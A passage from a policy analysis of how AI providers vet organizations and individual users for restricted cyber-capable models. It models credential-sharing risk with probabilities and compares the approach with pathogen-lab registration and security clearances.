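Anthropic expanded its identity checks in the following months, but the published changes don't cover the ordinary users in an approved organization. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the first change, a new privacy policy, to June 8, four days before the order, so the order didn't prompt it. From July 8 the policy let Anthropic ask people to confirm their age or identity. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, this applies only to consumer accounts, not to Team or Enterprise plans or the developer platform. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying it would affect a small group of users with flagged accounts, who could use it to appeal.

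The second change was business verification, in which one person verifies the organization. In June, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described checks on individuals only. Anthropic had added business verification by the end of August, but the page doesn't mention checking anyone else at the organization. Anthropic may have made the change because of the order, but it also needed a way to verify applicants to its growing cyber program.

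When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster sharing of information about misuse, joint research and work on a common industry standard. These commitments don't include identity checks on users.

If the government issued a similar order today, Anthropic probably still couldn't sort a bank's testers by nationality within 90 minutes. It could ask the administrator it had verified, who could ask the personnel department. Anthropic may not know even a verified individual's nationality, because it accepts driver's licenses, which usually don't show citizenship.

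Checking nationality more thoroughly would have its own drawbacks. In October, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the company gave more weight to users' passports than to where they lived or what they had done with the model.

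### How small risks add up

Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of passing on access to an unvetted person, independently of everyone else. The rate is only an illustration, because the surveys of password sharing don't measure it. If *p* is the yearly chance for one user and *n* is the number of users, then:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Users | Example | Expected cases per year | Chance of at least one |
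|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | One full Specialized Access team | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 75 | One full Red Team Access team | 0.075 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 200 organizations with 5 users each | 1 | 63% |
| 15,000 | 200 organizations with 75 users each | 15 | Over 99.9999% |

A bank with 75 users can reasonably expect no cases of credential sharing in a year, but a provider with 200 such customers should expect more than one a month. The bank's manager may therefore sincerely think sharing is unlikely, even though the provider has to plan for it.

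The result for 15,000 users doesn't depend much on the exact rate. At 1 in 10,000, the provider would expect 1.5 cases per year and have a 78% chance of at least one. That chance would fall below 10% only if the rate were under about 1 in 142,000. The real rate could be well above 1 in 1,000, since one in five employees in Gallagher's poll had shared a work login or password outside their organization.

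The independence assumption is more questionable. Colleagues have the same managers, tools and deadlines, so if one tester at a bank lends a login, the others are probably more likely to do it too. This doesn't change the expected number of cases, but it can greatly change the chance of having none. Here are three versions of the same program, all with an average rate of 1 in 1,000:

| How the risk is distributed among 15,000 users | Expected cases per year | Chance of at least one |
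|---|---|---|
| Every user has the same independent risk | 15 | Over 99.9999% |
| All the risk is in 20 of the 200 organizations, at 1 in 100 per user | 15 | Over 99.9999% |
| In each organization, either all 75 users pass on access or none do | 15 | 18% |

The third version is deliberately extreme. People usually lend logins one at a time, so a real program is probably closer to the second, where a few careless organizations account for most cases. If so, a provider would gain more from finding those organizations than from adding a check for everyone.

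These numbers partly support security executive David Lindner's claim that a leak of Mythos Preview was nearly inevitable with so many partners, since at least one case is very likely in a large program. But the risk depends on the number of users rather than the number of partners, so 50 organizations with 300 users each would carry the same risk as 200 with 75. His explanation also fits the Mythos Preview case poorly, because the outsiders reportedly got in through a supplier on launch day. Even if each of the roughly 50 launch organizations had 75 users, the chance of a case on any given day would have been only about 1% (3,750 × 0.001 ÷ 365).

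Vetting can't realistically bring the number of cases in a large program to zero. If it halved the rate from 15 cases per year to 7.5, the provider would still almost certainly have at least one each year. Most cases might be harmless. If one recipient in 100 wanted to attack somebody, the original 15 cases per year would include an attacker about once every seven years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one attacker could do before somebody noticed.

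### Why vet organizations

An employer knows its staff and can add a defender within minutes. It can also discipline people, which makes its rules more credible. For example, the bank can fire a tester, which is a stronger penalty than a provider closing the tester's account.

The bank also has a strong incentive to be careful, because if one employee misused the model, the whole team could lose access and the bank could be left with the legal bill. If the provider vetted each person itself, this incentive might weaken, because managers could start to assume that anyone who had passed was safe.

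However, a manager who works with a tester and values their skill may never ask about debts or outside contacts, and the provider has only the bank's word that it ran background checks. The bank can also discipline a tester only for misconduct it discovers.

The law can limit what an employer learns. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A company may not want to show a candidate its counterintelligence findings. But the rules protect ordinary applicants from secret and possibly false reports, so removing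 them for every software tester would be hard to justify. Just Security suggests that the federal government could instead keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

### Why vet individuals

Individuals, rather than organizations, lend logins. If a provider checks a person directly, that person has made their own promise and could lose access at every future employer by breaking it.

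Staff also change while the approval stays in place. If a fifth of a bank's team leaves each year, about half of the original members will remain after three years (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Even if the bank was right to trust everyone on the team when it applied, the provider now also relies on its judgment of the people who joined later.

The main weakness of individual checks is that much sharing has little to do with the kind of person who does it. Most of the Israeli medical students who borrowed logins because they had no accounts would probably have passed an identity check, as would the people who lent to them. Their hospitals could have prevented much of the sharing by creating accounts on the first day of a rotation, but a provider's identity checks don't make a customer's IT department faster.

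Individual vetting is more useful against people who seek access in order to misuse it, but a careful attacker may choose a recruit with a clean record. A rule based on nationality would exclude many honest people and miss every dangerous citizen. Just Security therefore argues for looking at a person's contacts and conduct. It points to US arms export rules, under which some companies screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. Such a review reveals more about risk than nationality does, but it is more intrusive and takes longer.

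### Dangerous pathogens and the people who handle them

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, registers laboratories that want to work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. It also approves every person who will have access to them.

A laboratory registers in three steps:

1. It submits an application that describes its facilities, the agents it wants, the work and where it will take place. The application also lists everyone who will have access.
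2. Inspectors visit the site to verify the information and check compliance.
3. If the laboratory meets the rules, the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory usually has to renew every three years.

Each person goes through a separate process. The laboratory adds the person to its registration and receives an identifying number for the application. A first-time applicant then mails a form and two fingerprint cards to the FBI, which searches electronic records for anything that legally bars access, such as a serious conviction. The health or agriculture department then decides. An assessment is valid for three years. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* prohibits a laboratory from giving access to an unapproved person and prohibits that person from taking it.

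At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved individuals. Some individuals worked at more than one site, so there were 9,225 approvals, or about 40 per organization. Checking 20 users at each Daybreak organization would mean assessing more than four times as many people as the program had approved.

Registering an organization can take years. The Federal Select Agent Program had fifteen applications for new registrations under review during 2024, two of them from 2019. It approved seven that year, including one of the two from 2019. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still waiting at the end of the year. Inspection reports are quicker. In 2025 the program issued final reports in an average of 19 business days and met its 30-day target in 88% of cases. A new specialist can't be added the same night, if only because fingerprints must be mailed. Someone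 with a current assessment can email the form and normally doesn't need to send fingerprints again.

### What the pathogen checks catch

The individual check excludes few people. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven were in the US unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one had a disqualifying mental health ruling and one was under indictment. Four appealed and lost.

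Those 18 refusals were about 0.4% of the decisions. If the people refused would have been ten times as likely as everyone else to pass on access, excluding them would prevent only about 4% of cases. In the program with 15,000 users, the expected number of cases would fall from 15 to about 14.4 per year. The check may be more valuable than that, because it also discourages people with disqualifying records from applying and laboratories from nominating them. But a records search at an AI provider probably wouldn't prevent most sharing.

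The program's security record for 2024 was fairly good. It received no reports of theft and nine reports of losses. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight losses came from record-keeping problems, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. The program also received 273 reports of releases, including accidental exposures, but these are a safety problem and provide little evidence about whether the right people had access.

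The program notified the FBI of 14 security matters that year. Besides the nine losses, they included agents found in the wrong place, a trespasser who didn't reach a registered area, a suspicious email and a former employee associated with a loss. None of the descriptions mentions an unapproved person gaining access, although the program gives that as an example of what it would report to the FBI.

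This record may be incomplete, because a case is reported only if somebody notices it, and a scientist who quietly let a friend into the laboratory might leave no trace. The record would be encouraging if it were complete, since at a yearly rate of 1 in 3,000 per person, a group of 8,902 people would have only about a 5% chance of getting through a year without a case. Even then, the FBI check alone couldn't be credited with the low number, because laboratories also have locks, inventories and colleagues who recognize strangers.

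The program has had more trouble with organizations that weren't registered. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a government notice, reports that regulated agents have been found at least 100 times since 2003 in facilities without permission to hold them. Checking every person at a registered laboratory does nothing about agents kept somewhere else. An AI provider has the same kind of problem when an outside testing firm has a copied key.

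### Security clearances

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work for the US government, but that clearance doesn't extend to its staff. Each employee who handles classified information must also have a personnel clearance and need that particular information for their work.

The government investigates people more deeply when their position would let them do more damage. For the most sensitive roles, it considers risks such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and it can keep checking after it grants a clearance. Just Security recommends a similar scale for AI companies' own employees. Most would need only basic checks, people who run cyber evaluations would have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. The same reasoning supports requiring individual checks for Specialized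 Access before requiring any for Defense Access.

Even thorough background investigations don't reliably prevent credential sharing. Edward Snowden and the NSA employee who lent him a digital certificate both had clearances, but the employee still made his own choice to trust him.

### How software access differs

| | Dangerous pathogens | Mythos 5.2 under Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the organization | Application and site inspection | Application and supporting documents |
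| Check on each user | FBI records search and government approval | The employer's own background check |
| Names in the application | Everyone who will have access | The applicant and the team lead |
| Adding a user | After federal approval | An administrator can do it in minutes |
| Sharing without leaving the building | Usually requires bringing the person in | Possible with a login or an open session |
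| Stopping access | Remove the person and secure the material | Revoke the credential |
| Record of use | Inventories and laboratory records | Requests that pass through the provider |

Access to software is harder to control than access to a pathogen because people can use software remotely. Someone who wants to use a pathogen in a registered laboratory has to enter the laboratory, where a guard or colleague may stop them. A contractor on another continent can use a bank's login without anyone at the bank seeing them. An annual inspection of the bank's offices would reveal little about this remote use, because the inspector might find every approved tester at the right desk.

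An AI provider, however, can revoke a borrowed login in seconds and can often review what the borrower asked. If a scientist takes a vial of a pathogen home, the government has to find it, and the scientist may have grown more by then. This difference makes it more reasonable to let some people start using a model before their checks are complete. The provider loses this advantage once the model has written working attack code, because the borrower can keep and copy the code.

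Restricted models also change much faster than pathogens. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview. A five-year registration process would be useless for either model, and even a one-month check on each person could use up much of the time in which defenders have an advantage. But a person's approval could remain valid after the model is replaced. The pathogen program already lets one assessment support work at several sites, and an AI provider could do the same for contractors. A tester who had passed the check in advance could then join a bank's team during an attack without borrowing a login.

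The pathogen rules also cover unexpected discoveries. An unregistered hospital laboratory may find a dangerous agent in a patient's sample, and it would make no sense to forbid staff to handle a sample they already have. The laboratory has to report the discovery and then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. In 2024 the program approved 22 such transfers. The same principle would support giving an emergency defender a temporary seat, with a report to the provider and the normal check afterward.
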